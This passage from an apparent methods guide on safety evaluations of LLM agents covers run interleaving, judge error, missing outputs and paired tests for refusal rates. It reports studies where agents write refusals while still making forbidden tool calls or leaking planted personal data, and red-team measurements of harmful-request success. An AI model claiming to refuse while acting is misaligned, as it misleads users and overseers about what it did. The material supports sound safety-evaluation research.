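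*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a reversal even with a dated model version, which should be safer than an undated one. The authors used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate an agent and measured how the evaluations influenced the agent's preferences. They found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero effect in all eight in June. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in their own software also seems possible, especially given the exact zeros.

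### Alternating between the arms

The usual protection against such changes is interleaving, which means running both arms of a pair close together and choosing at random which goes first. Let g(t) be the amount by which conditions at time t raise or lower the outcome. Apart from random variation, the measured difference for case i is

τ_i + g(t_A) − g(t_D)

where τ_i is the architecture's effect on that case, and t_A and t_D are the times of the two runs. If the runs are minutes apart, the two values of g will usually be almost equal.

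Suppose a model's refusal rate falls by one point a day, and a researcher runs the direct-call arm for five days and then the architecture arm for five days. The arms are five days apart on average, so the architecture will appear to lower the refusal rate by 5 points even if it has no effect. If the researcher instead runs the arms in pairs, with the two runs of each pair ten minutes apart, the error is about 0.007 points, and randomizing the order within pairs will make it positive for some pairs and negative for others.

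Random order also protects against effects of going first or second. If the direct call always went first and the provider slowed down or blocked the account after a burst of harmful requests, the slowdown or block would affect the architecture arm more. Researchers still need to reset the tools' data between runs.

Failed calls can undo the interleaving. If one run fails and the researchers repeat only that run the next day, the pair is no longer close together in time, so they should repeat both. They should also report the failures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports API errors in 95 of 150 trials in one test of GPT-5.5. A later repeat gave a different result, but so many of the original trials were missing that the authors couldn't tell whether the model had changed.

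Even when runs are interleaved, a model change partway through makes the estimate an average over two versions, so researchers should check for changes and report the pairs before and after a change separately. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking hourly with their one-letter test would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the test needs.

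Maloyan and Namiot, unlike Gasmi and colleagues, don't mention run order, so a change in the service between their two arms remains possible.

### An interleaved control experiment

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tests whether labelling a message as coming from another agent makes a model more likely to refuse a malicious request in it. Han added an interleaved control after finding a large change between batches. When Han repeated the unlabelled condition from an earlier study on two agent frameworks, the refusal rate fell from 39% to 16% on OpenClaw and from 34% to 26% on Claude Code. The cause is unclear, partly because one of the five models on OpenClaw had a much lower token limit in the repeat.

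Han did 120 runs in one day to separate the label's effect from changes in the service. Each of the five models ran on both frameworks, which gave ten blocks. Each block had six runs without a label and six with a weak label, in a random order that allowed at most two runs of the same kind in a row.

| Framework | Refusals without a label | Refusals with a weak label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 4 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
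| Claude Code | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

On both frameworks, refusals were more common with the label, but one model, GLM-5.3, accounts for six of the eight additional refusals. Refusals rose in five of the ten blocks, fell in one and stayed the same in four. Han treats the experiment as evidence only about the direction of the label's effect, which is sensible with so few runs.

The unlabelled refusal rates that day, 13% on OpenClaw and 27% on Claude Code, were close to those in Han's newer batch. In the interleaved runs on OpenClaw, refusals were 10 points higher with the label (23%) than without it. If Han had instead compared those labelled runs with the older unlabelled batch (39%), the label would have appeared to lower refusals by 16 points.

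## Scoring both arms alike

A judge (a person, a set of rules or another model) decides which transcripts from each arm contain a refusal or a successful attack. If the judge applies different criteria to the two arms, or makes more mistakes in one, the measured rates can differ even if the model behaved identically in both.

### Refusing in text and refusing to act

A chatbot can refuse only in words, but an agent can also refuse by not calling a tool. Its words and actions may not match. It may send an email and then write "I can't help with that", or it may not send the email and say nothing about it.

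Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models' actions contradict their words. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, harmful requests in six regulated fields, for example a request for confidential patient records. The models had mock tools that returned data with planted personal details. The 13,533 runs were split about evenly among neutral system prompts, ones with safety instructions, and ones that encouraged tool use.

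Each run got two labels. A program checked whether the agent had attempted a forbidden tool call, and a list of text patterns checked whether its final message was a refusal. A refusal counted only if the message contained none of the planted details. For GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use, the published rates imply roughly this split:

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call | Total |
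|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in text | 7% | 28% | 35% |
| No refusal in text | 9% | 56% | 65% |
| Total | 16% | 84% | 100% |

A researcher would call 35% of these runs safe by counting text refusals, but only 16% by counting forbidden calls. The runs are the same, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from the choice of outcome. GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%). With the same prompt, the share was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Safety instructions made text refusals with forbidden calls rarer, but 219 remained, including some from every model.

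The paper describes the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but the scoring used the agent's final message, which came after all its calls. Some agents may have looked up the data, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. How much that matters depends on the tool. Reading a record may do little harm if nothing leaves the system, but refusing after a payment has gone through doesn't reverse it.

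In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same pattern in seven small open-weight models. Each model received a web address, a tool for fetching the page, and a harmful task to carry out with the page's contents. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it then wrote a refusal in the same turn. A judge that reads only the text would count all of these cases as refusals.

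Counting only tool calls can be just as misleading. Mistral-7B called the tool on 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from memory instead. Nawal and colleagues therefore used one judge for all responses, with or without a call, and split the total harm in two:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

For Mistral-7B, which looked safest by its tool calls, this is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%, the third-highest rate of harmful answers among the seven models.

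A model can also look safe because it rarely uses tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude with the neutral prompt avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An architecture that makes tools awkward to use could therefore lower the ASR just by reducing tool use. Including harmless tasks in both arms would reveal this, because the agent would fail at those too. Comparing only the runs that contain a call is less reliable, because the architecture can affect which runs contain one.

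### Comparing chat text with tool calls

The choice of outcome confounds the comparison when one arm is a chatbot and the other an agent. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group presents the same harmful or harmless intent as a plain chat request, a request to a model with tools, and a request with tools and added jailbreak-style pressure. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models, including 384 harmful groups per model. A judge model labelled refusals in chat, while fixed rules checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as a trade without an approval ticket.

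Their main measure is the share of requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools. The last two columns of the table show it. The first column is 100% minus the chat refusal rate.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Refused in chat, unsafe with tools | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
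| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command-R-7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The gap of up to 66% in the paper's conclusion comes from one model under pressure. With ordinary tool prompts, the range is 10% to 52%.

This measure can only show changes for the worse, because it leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but didn't act on with tools. For Command-R, those were about 29% of all harmful requests, while only 6.5% went from a refusal in chat to an unsafe call. If we compare the first two columns instead, tools seem to make Qwen and Llama less safe and the other three models safer.

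That comparison isn't sound either, because a chat answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a model may make no unsafe calls only because it didn't use its tools. Command-R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. But if two reasonable measures show opposite effects for three of five models, we can't tell from the data whether tools made those models less safe.

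The wording also changed, because the chat prompts don't mention tools and the tool prompts name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the unsafe calls to the tools alone. *Mind the GAP*, which they describe as an earlier comparison of chat with tools, had no chat arm. It scored text and calls from the same runs, so it shows that the two outcomes can disagree, not that adding tools makes a model less safe.

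A model's refusals in text are still related to its refusals to act. Gupta and colleagues found a signal in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. A weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level removed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It removed 90% in Gemma, mostly because Gemma stopped calling tools. Nawal and colleagues trained their models on refusals in plain text. In three models, this cut calls on harmful requests by 20 to 62 points and preserved at least 95% of calls on harmless requests. In the other four, the training also reduced or broke ordinary tool use. Refusals in text are therefore some evidence of how a model will act, but too weak to replace measuring its actions.

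Comparing MCP with function calling avoids most of these problems, because both arms can call tools and the same program can check the calls from both. Comparing a chatbot with an agent requires an outcome that both can produce, such as whether the response contains or carries out any part of the harmful task. Researchers can then report the agent's text refusals and forbidden calls separately.

### How judge errors create a gap

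Even with one outcome definition, the judge will make mistakes. Let p be the true refusal rate in an arm. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of non-refusals that it correctly leaves alone. The judge records a refusal in two situations: when it recognises a real one, and when it mistakes something else for one. So

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

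Suppose the model refuses 40% of requests in both arms. The judge correctly labels 95% of non-refusals in both, but it recognises 95% of refusals in the direct-call arm and only 80% in the architecture arm, perhaps because an agent's refusals are longer and come after several steps.

| | Direct-call arm | Architecture arm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the judge recognises | 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% | 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% |
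| Other outputs it calls refusals | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% |
| Observed refusal rate | 41% | 35% |

The judge has created a gap of 6 percentage points where none exists. When the true rate is the same in both arms, the false gap is

p × (sensitivity_A − sensitivity_D) + (1 − p) × (specificity_D − specificity_A)

where A is the architecture arm and D the direct-call arm.

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, its errors shrink a real gap but can't create one. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, a true gap of 15 points would appear as 13.5.

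Pairing doesn't remove the problem. If the 40 refusals in the example are the same cases in both arms, none of the 100 pairs is truly discordant. With independent errors, the judge would still label about 10 pairs as refused only in the direct-call arm and about 4 as refused only in the architecture arm.

A single accuracy figure can hide the error. The judge in the example scores 95% of the outputs correctly in one arm and 89% in the other, so a paper could truthfully report 92% accuracy.

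Accuracy varies between conditions even when the judge is a fixed program. Cartagena and Teixeira included harmless tasks, on which their program should never have found a forbidden call. It found one in 1.8% of these runs with the neutral prompt and 7.7% with the prompt that encouraged tool use, because the second prompt led the models to make more calls of every kind. The rate also ranged from 0% for Claude to 14.2% for DeepSeek. In one run, DeepSeek requested an entire configuration file to check a single setting, and the program counted this as an attempt to expose secrets. Any architecture that leads to more tool calls could produce more false alarms.

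Judge models have similar trouble with some outputs. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, two judge models agreed on every sampled output from Mistral-7B but on only 79.6% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. When Nawal and colleagues raised the threshold for "harmful" by one point on a five-point scale, the share of responses after a call that counted as harmful fell from 51% to 18% for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed at 100% for Mistral-7B, which had made only 23 calls.

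### What rescoring changed

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compared direct calls with three scaffolds. An earlier version of the paper used keyword rules to detect refusals, although his registered plan called for a judge model. He later had Gemini 3 Flash rescore all 11,622 responses in the refusal benchmark. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect).

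The new scores changed four of five exploratory findings:

| Finding | Keyword rules | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 pp | −13.7 pp |
| Drop in three-way agreement | −28.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| "Boundary softening" in DeepSeek | −14.2 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Information leaks in sub-calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of "safety architecture" | Three distinct types | Distinct only on clear-cut requests |

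Gringras concludes that the keyword rules would have created, reversed or overstated these four findings. The paper labels both the second and third as reversed, but the second disappeared. He explains that keyword rules can misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance. Direct answers contain less of this reasoning, so the error would probably be more common in the scaffolded arms, and this imbalance would produce a false gap.

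The judge model is probably better, but the evidence for that comes from other models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label as the judge in 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons. In a check of about 50 responses from the same benchmark, agreement with GPT-5.2 was only moderate (kappa 0.49). Models can also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right.

Software bugs can distort scores more than a poor judge does. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found that a faulty text pattern had created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual knowledge. He caught it by reading raw responses next to their scores. This check takes about an hour and is worth doing before running any statistics.

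### Missing and unreadable outputs

Some runs end with nothing to score. How a study handles them can reverse a small effect, as it did for Gemini's multiple-choice answers in the ReAct scaffold. The first two rows below are Gringras's results, and the third is derived from the same figures.

| Unreadable answers | Safe, direct call | Safe, ReAct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as unsafe | 93.5% | 91.8% | −1.6 pp |
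| Leave out | 94.4% | 95.0% | +0.6 pp |
| Count as safe | 94.5% | 95.2% | +0.7 pp |

A stricter check assumes the worst in one arm and the best in the other. If all of Gemini's unreadable ReAct answers were unsafe and all of its unreadable direct answers were safe, ReAct would score 2.7 points lower than the direct call. Under the opposite assumption, it would score 1.7 points higher. The width of this range is always the sum of the two missing rates, here 1.0 + 3.4 = 4.4 points. Because the range includes zero, the data can't show which condition was safer for Gemini. For Claude Opus in the map-reduce scaffold, the same calculation gives a drop of 9.0 to 15.0 points, so its safety score fell whatever the unreadable answers contained.

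Counting an unreadable answer as unsafe makes sense to someone who wants to deploy the scaffold, because a system that produces such answers has failed. But an unreadable answer is weak evidence that the model became less safe. Leaving these answers out can bias the comparison, since the remaining items may be easier in one arm than in the other. In a paired design, researchers who leave out an answer should at least leave out the matching answer from the other arm.

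An empty output is neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so it lowers both the refusal rate, which makes the arm look less safe, and the attack success rate, which makes it look safer. Researchers should report the number of empty outputs in each arm next to both rates.

They should also write the rules for such cases before they see any results. One workable set is:

| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
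| The API returns an error | Repeat both runs of the pair, up to a fixed number of times |
| The output stops at the token limit | Score the text and calls it contains |
| The output is empty | Count neither a refusal nor a successful attack |
| A tool times out | Keep the run and score what the agent did |
| A tool call has the wrong format | Count it as an attempt if the intended action is clear |
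| The judge returns no label | Run the same judge again, then ask a person |

The rule for scoring malformed calls matters when one architecture produces more of them. Nawal and colleagues counted only well-formed calls, which is fine when every condition uses the same interface. In a comparison of two interfaces, that rule would make the less reliable one look safer.

Rerunning the judge later carries a small risk because the judge may have changed. Gringras had to rescore 996 responses after judge failures, so he also repeated 10,870 existing labels as a check. The new labels matched 98.3% of the old ones.

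### Definitions, blinding and human checks

An outcome definition should name the event and when it counts. In some runs of *Mind the GAP*, a separate program blocked forbidden calls. With the neutral prompt, the models attempted these calls about as often as they did without the blocker, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. If only one arm of an experiment had such a blocker, the architecture would appear to have no effect on attempts and a large effect on leaks. Both results would be correct, so researchers should record both and decide in advance which answers their question.

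The judge also shouldn't know which arm an output came from. Gasmi and colleagues withheld this from their judge when they compared MCP with function calling, and Gringras's procedure removes traces of the scaffold from each response before scoring. For MCP and function calling, a script can convert both arms' transcripts to one format, with the same tool names and no server prefixes or protocol messages.

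Even with these traces removed, the length and style of an answer may reveal the arm, and a script that deletes too much may delete the refusal itself. Researchers can test the blinding by asking the judge to guess the arm of each answer in a sample with equal numbers from both. If much more than half the guesses are right, the blinding has failed.

Gringras considers blinding unnecessary where a program extracts a multiple-choice answer. Expectations can't bias a program, but it can still fail more often on one arm's format, as it did with Gemini's ReAct answers.

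The remaining safeguard is to have people label a sample from each arm separately. The sample has to include outputs that the judge didn't mark as refusals, because that's where the missed ones are. With the judge's accuracy in each arm, researchers can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the worked example, this gives 0.36 / 0.90 for the direct-call arm and 0.30 / 0.75 for the architecture arm, or 40% for both.

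However, the accuracy of the correction depends on the labelled sample. If the sensitivity of 0.80 came from 50 human-labelled refusals, its 95% margin of error would be about 11 points. The corrected rate would be 46% if the true sensitivity were 0.70 and 35% if it were 0.90, a range too wide to establish whether a 6-point gap is real. With 200 refusals, the margin falls to about 5.5 points, but at a refusal rate of 40%, that requires labelling around 500 outputs in each arm.

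For an experiment with 100 pairs, it's simpler to have people label all 200 outputs without knowing which arm each came from. Human labels can be wrong too. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a human annotator and the judge model disagreed on 14% of 400 outputs, and the human may have been wrong in some of those cases. A second annotator would show how many cases are ambiguous, and researchers could then check whether the gap between the arms depends on them.

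## Tests for small paired samples of refusals

Once every output has a label, researchers can count the refusals in each arm and test whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Specialised tests of language models often have only tens to hundreds of cases, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With so few cases, standard statistical tests can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

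Suppose 50 harmful requests went into both arms, with these results:

| | Refusal in architecture arm | No refusal in architecture arm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in direct-call arm | 20 | 9 |
| No refusal in direct-call arm | 2 | 19 |

The model refused 29 requests (58%) in the direct-call arm and 22 (44%) in the architecture arm, a fall of 14 percentage points. In 9 of the 11 discordant pairs, it refused only in the direct-call arm (b = 9), and in the other 2 it refused only in the architecture arm (c = 2).

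A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the architecture has no effect. Many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Six common tests give p-values between 0.033 and 0.16 for this table, so whether researchers report a significant effect depends on which test they choose.

### Why only discordant pairs count

If the architecture has no effect, the model refuses a given case with the same probability, q, in both arms. The chance that it refuses only in the direct-call arm is then q(1 − q), and so is the chance that it refuses only in the architecture arm. This holds for easy and hard cases, so each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the 11 discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would plausibly produce.

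The other 39 pairs had the same result in both arms, so they don't affect McNemar's test. If the researchers added 950 requests that the model refuses in both arms, the gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to 0.7, but the p-value would stay the same. A report therefore needs to include the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

The test also detects only a net change. If an architecture makes a model refuse ten more cases of one kind and ten fewer of another, b equals c and the p-value is 1. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical agents for bias, simulated 10-point effects in opposite directions for different cases. McNemar's test was significant in at most 5.2% of the simulations, hardly more often than when there was no effect. Publishing b and c for each type of attack makes such cancellation visible.

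### Four versions of McNemar's test

The exact version works directly with the coin tosses. The probability of k heads in m tosses of a fair coin is

P(k) = C(m, k) / 2^m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of m. For 11 tosses, the probability of two heads or fewer is (1 + 11 + 55) / 2048 = 0.033. An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles this to 0.065. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses this version and gives the one line of Python it takes: `scipy.stats.binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`.

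The exact test is cautious because discordant pairs come in whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With 11 discordant pairs, a 10–1 split has a p-value of 0.012 and a 9–2 split has 0.065, with nothing in between. A researcher who uses a threshold of 0.05 will therefore call only 10–1 or 11–0 splits significant. If the architecture has no effect, those occur 1.2% of the time, far less often than the 5% the researcher was willing to accept.

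The mid-p version reduces this caution by counting only half the probability of the observed split. In the example, this gives (1 + 11 + 55/2) / 2048 = 0.0193, or 0.039 after doubling. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018) explain why this helps. If there is no effect, an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Exact p-values for counts tend to be too high, but mid-p values average 0.5.

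The chi-square version replaces the coin tosses with a smooth normal curve. In m tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √m, so the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 7 / √11 = 2.11

which gives p = 0.035. Papers usually report its square, χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 4.45. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English.

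The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 36 / 11 = 3.27

This gives p = 0.070. The subtraction corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts, and it brings the p-value close to the exact test's. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this correction for all its paired comparisons.

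### Six answers from one table

The next table adds two tests that don't belong to the McNemar family.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.14 / 0.064 = 2.19 | 0.033 |
| McNemar, chi-square | 49 / 11 = 4.45 | 0.035 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 2 × 39.5 / 2048 | 0.039 |
| McNemar, exact | 2 × 67 / 2048 | 0.065 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 36 / 11 = 3.27 | 0.070 |
| Unpaired z-test | 0.14 / 0.100 = 1.40 | 0.16 |

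The unpaired z-test is the wrong test here because it treats the 100 outputs as if they came from 100 unrelated requests. This loses the precision gained by pairing and raises the standard error from about 6.3 points to 10. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, a simulation study of matched medical samples, found a milder form of the same problem. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the matching were too wide and contained the true value about 97% of the time.

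The other five tests are all in common use, and three of them give a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who runs all five and reports the most favourable result is in effect always using the least cautious test. A one-sided test, which tests for a change in one direction only, gives an exact p-value of 0.033 for this table. If the researcher chooses the direction after seeing the results, a 5% threshold can produce false positives up to 10% of the time. The analysis plan should therefore specify the test, its version and whether it is one-sided or two-sided before anyone sees an outcome.

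### How often each version gives a false positive

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) calculated how often each version of the test finds an effect when none exists. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and various success rates, at a 5% significance threshold. They worked through every possible table instead of drawing random samples, so the false-positive rates contain no simulation error.

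| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | None |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | None |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.90% | 3.57% | None |

The exact and corrected versions are so conservative that they miss real effects more often. With 10 to 30 pairs, their average false-positive rate is only 0.9%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using either. They recommend mid-p, or the chi-square version if researchers can accept a false-positive rate slightly above 5%. They also tested an exact "unconditional" version, which considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs. It performed about as well as mid-p but is much harder to compute.

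Their advice against the exact test is a little too strong, because their false-positive rates are averages over experiments with different numbers of discordant pairs. With 11 discordant pairs, a 9–2 split is significant under mid-p, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 6.5% of the time. With ten, mid-p requires a 9–1 split, and one at least that uneven happens by chance 2.1% of the time. The average over different numbers of pairs is below 5%. Someone who runs many experiments can rely on that average, but someone who needs a guarantee for a single experiment, perhaps because a vendor will dispute the result, has a good reason to prefer the exact test.

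For small samples, the choice between chi-square and mid-p rarely matters. Both versions find the same splits significant at the 5% level for any number of discordant pairs from 5 to 20. With four discordant pairs, a 4–0 split is significant under the chi-square version but not under mid-p.

With a larger sample, the versions of the test agree more closely, but a fixed threshold is still a problem. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated tests with 500 pairs and found that all four versions had false-positive rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. The exact and corrected versions detected a real effect about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the other two. Kotawala also gives a real example in which two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 benchmark questions. The chi-square p-value is 0.049 and the exact one is 0.054, so close that it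 would be odd to draw opposite conclusions from them.

### At least six discordant pairs

The exact two-sided test can't reach significance with five discordant pairs, however they split. If all m discordant pairs go in the same direction, the p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. The continuity-corrected version also needs six, while mid-p needs five and the chi-square version and the t-test need four. The table gives the p-values when all the discordant pairs go in one direction:

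| Discordant pairs | Exact | Corrected | Mid-p | Chi-square | Paired t-test, 50 pairs in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

Researchers can easily end up below this minimum with a respectable number of cases. If a model refuses 96% of requests in one arm and nearly as many in the other, 50 pairs may include only two or three discordant ones. An exact test then has no chance of finding an effect, and a p-value above 0.05 says nothing about whether one exists. (How many cases a study needs, and how it can show that a difference is negligible, are separate calculations.)

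### The paired t-test on refusals

A paired t-test looks out of place here because its textbook form assumes normally distributed differences, while the difference for each case can only be −1, 0 or 1. But the test is much closer to McNemar's than it looks. With n pairs in total, the t statistic follows directly from the chi-square version's z:

t² = z² × (n − 1) / (n − z²)

In the example, this is 4.45 × 49 / 45.55 = 4.79, so t = 2.19. As n grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the two statistics become the same. With 50 pairs, the two tests agree at the 5% level for every table on which both can be computed. With 500 pairs of refusals, 80 of them discordant, the choice of test makes so little difference that using a paired t-test is not by itself a good reason to reject a paper.

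The t-test becomes unreliable when discordant pairs are few. With four discordant pairs, all in one direction, it gives p = 0.044. But if the architecture has no effect, four discordant pairs will all go in the same direction 12.5% of the time. Adding cases on which the arms agree doesn't help. With 1,000 pairs and the same four discordant ones, the t-test still gives p = 0.045, and the large total can hide the fact that the result depends on only four pairs. The chi-square version has the same weakness, but its formula explicitly includes the number of discordant pairs.

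The t-test is more useful for graded outcomes, such as a harm score from 1 to 5, for which McNemar's test doesn't work. Kotawala recommends a paired t-test or a paired bootstrap for those.

### Sign-flip tests

Sign-flip permutation tests also suit graded outcomes and don't assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the architecture has no effect, a case's difference between the arms, whatever its size, is as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing its sign gives an equally likely result. The test computes the average difference for every possible pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

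Ronald Fisher introduced the method in 1935 using Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. *Multiple testing* (2026) works through six of those pairs, which have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, while all 15 have 32,768. For larger samples, researchers can draw patterns at random. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding assistants, uses every pattern for up to 20 tasks and 100,000 random patterns for 36 tasks.

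For refusals, a sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test. Concordant pairs have a difference of zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing, and only the 11 discordant pairs affect the result. Of their 2,048 possible sign patterns, 134 are at least as uneven as 9–2, which gives a p-value of 134 / 2048 = 0.065. Reporting both tests therefore adds no evidence. The minimum p-value is also the same. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the p-value of a two-sided sign-flip test on F differences can't be below 2/2^F, so a result below 0.05 again requires at least six differences.

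### Intervals for the difference

Unlike a p-value, a confidence interval shows how large or small the architecture's effect could plausibly be. The simplest is the Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on a normal curve, so it has the same weakness as the t-test when discordant pairs are few. Two of the best-known better intervals for paired rates are Newcombe's and Tango's.

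Newcombe's method starts with a separate Wilson interval for each arm. (The Wilson interval is a standard interval for a single rate that stays between 0% and 100%.) Let p be the refusal rate in an arm, l and u the ends of its Wilson interval, and φ the correlation between the two arms' outcomes. The interval for p_A − p_D then has these limits:

lower = (p_A − p_D) − √[(p_A − l_A)² − 2φ(p_A − l_A)(u_D − p_D) + (u_D − p_D)²]

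upper = (p_A − p_D) + √[(u_A − p_A)² − 2φ(u_A − p_A)(p_D − l_D) + (p_D − l_D)²]

In the example, the Wilson intervals are 31.2% to 57.7% for the architecture arm and 44.2% to 70.6% for the direct-call arm. Their considerable overlap doesn't imply that the difference could be zero, because the arms' outcomes are correlated. With φ at 0.55 (after the method's small-sample correction), Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −26.1 to −1.0 points, which excludes zero.

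Tango's method tries out every possible true difference δ and keeps those that the data don't contradict. For each δ, it calculates

z(δ) = (c − b − nδ) / √[n(p_b + p_c − δ²)]

where p_b and p_c are the probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair that fit the data best if the true difference is δ. The interval contains every δ for which z(δ) is between −1.96 and 1.96. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to the chi-square version of McNemar's test, so Tango's interval excludes zero exactly when that test gives a p-value below 0.05.

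| Method | 95% interval for the change in refusals |
|---|---|
| Wald | −26.4 to −1.6 pp |
| Newcombe | −26.1 to −1.0 pp |
| Tango | −27.8 to −1.2 pp |

All three intervals exclude zero, though the exact test gives 0.065. A paper that reports the exact p-value with Tango's interval will seem to contradict itself unless it explains that the exact test is more conservative. Intervals can also be given a continuity correction. *Paired contrasts*, a guide to an R package for such comparisons, applies one to a medical study of 21 children that Fagerland and colleagues also use. Tango's interval for that study is −52 to −3 points without the correction and −56 to +3 with it.

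*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations in which Tango's interval was among the best at every sample size. Newcombe's interval is easier to check by hand, and either is fine for 50 pairs of refusals.

### Where the bootstrap collapses

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed cases with replacement and recalculating the result each time. For a paired experiment, it resamples whole pairs. It is popular because it needs no formula, but it can't draw an outcome that isn't already in the data.

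If a model refuses all 50 requests in one arm, every bootstrap resample also has 50 refusals, so the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval of 92.9% to 100% is more sensible, because the model might comply with some requests the researchers didn't try. Likewise, if none of 50 pairs is discordant, the bootstrap interval for the difference between arms is 0 to 0 points, while Tango's interval is −7.1 to +7.1 points.

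The bootstrap can mislead even when it doesn't collapse. Suppose four of 50 pairs are discordant, and in all four only the direct-call arm refused. Every resample is drawn from these 50 pairs, so none can show a higher refusal rate with the architecture. The 95% bootstrap interval is −16 to −2 points, which excludes zero, although the exact test gives p = 0.125.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. For a single model and 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons of two models, both normal-curve and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage when samples were small. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution over the possible rates and update it with the data.

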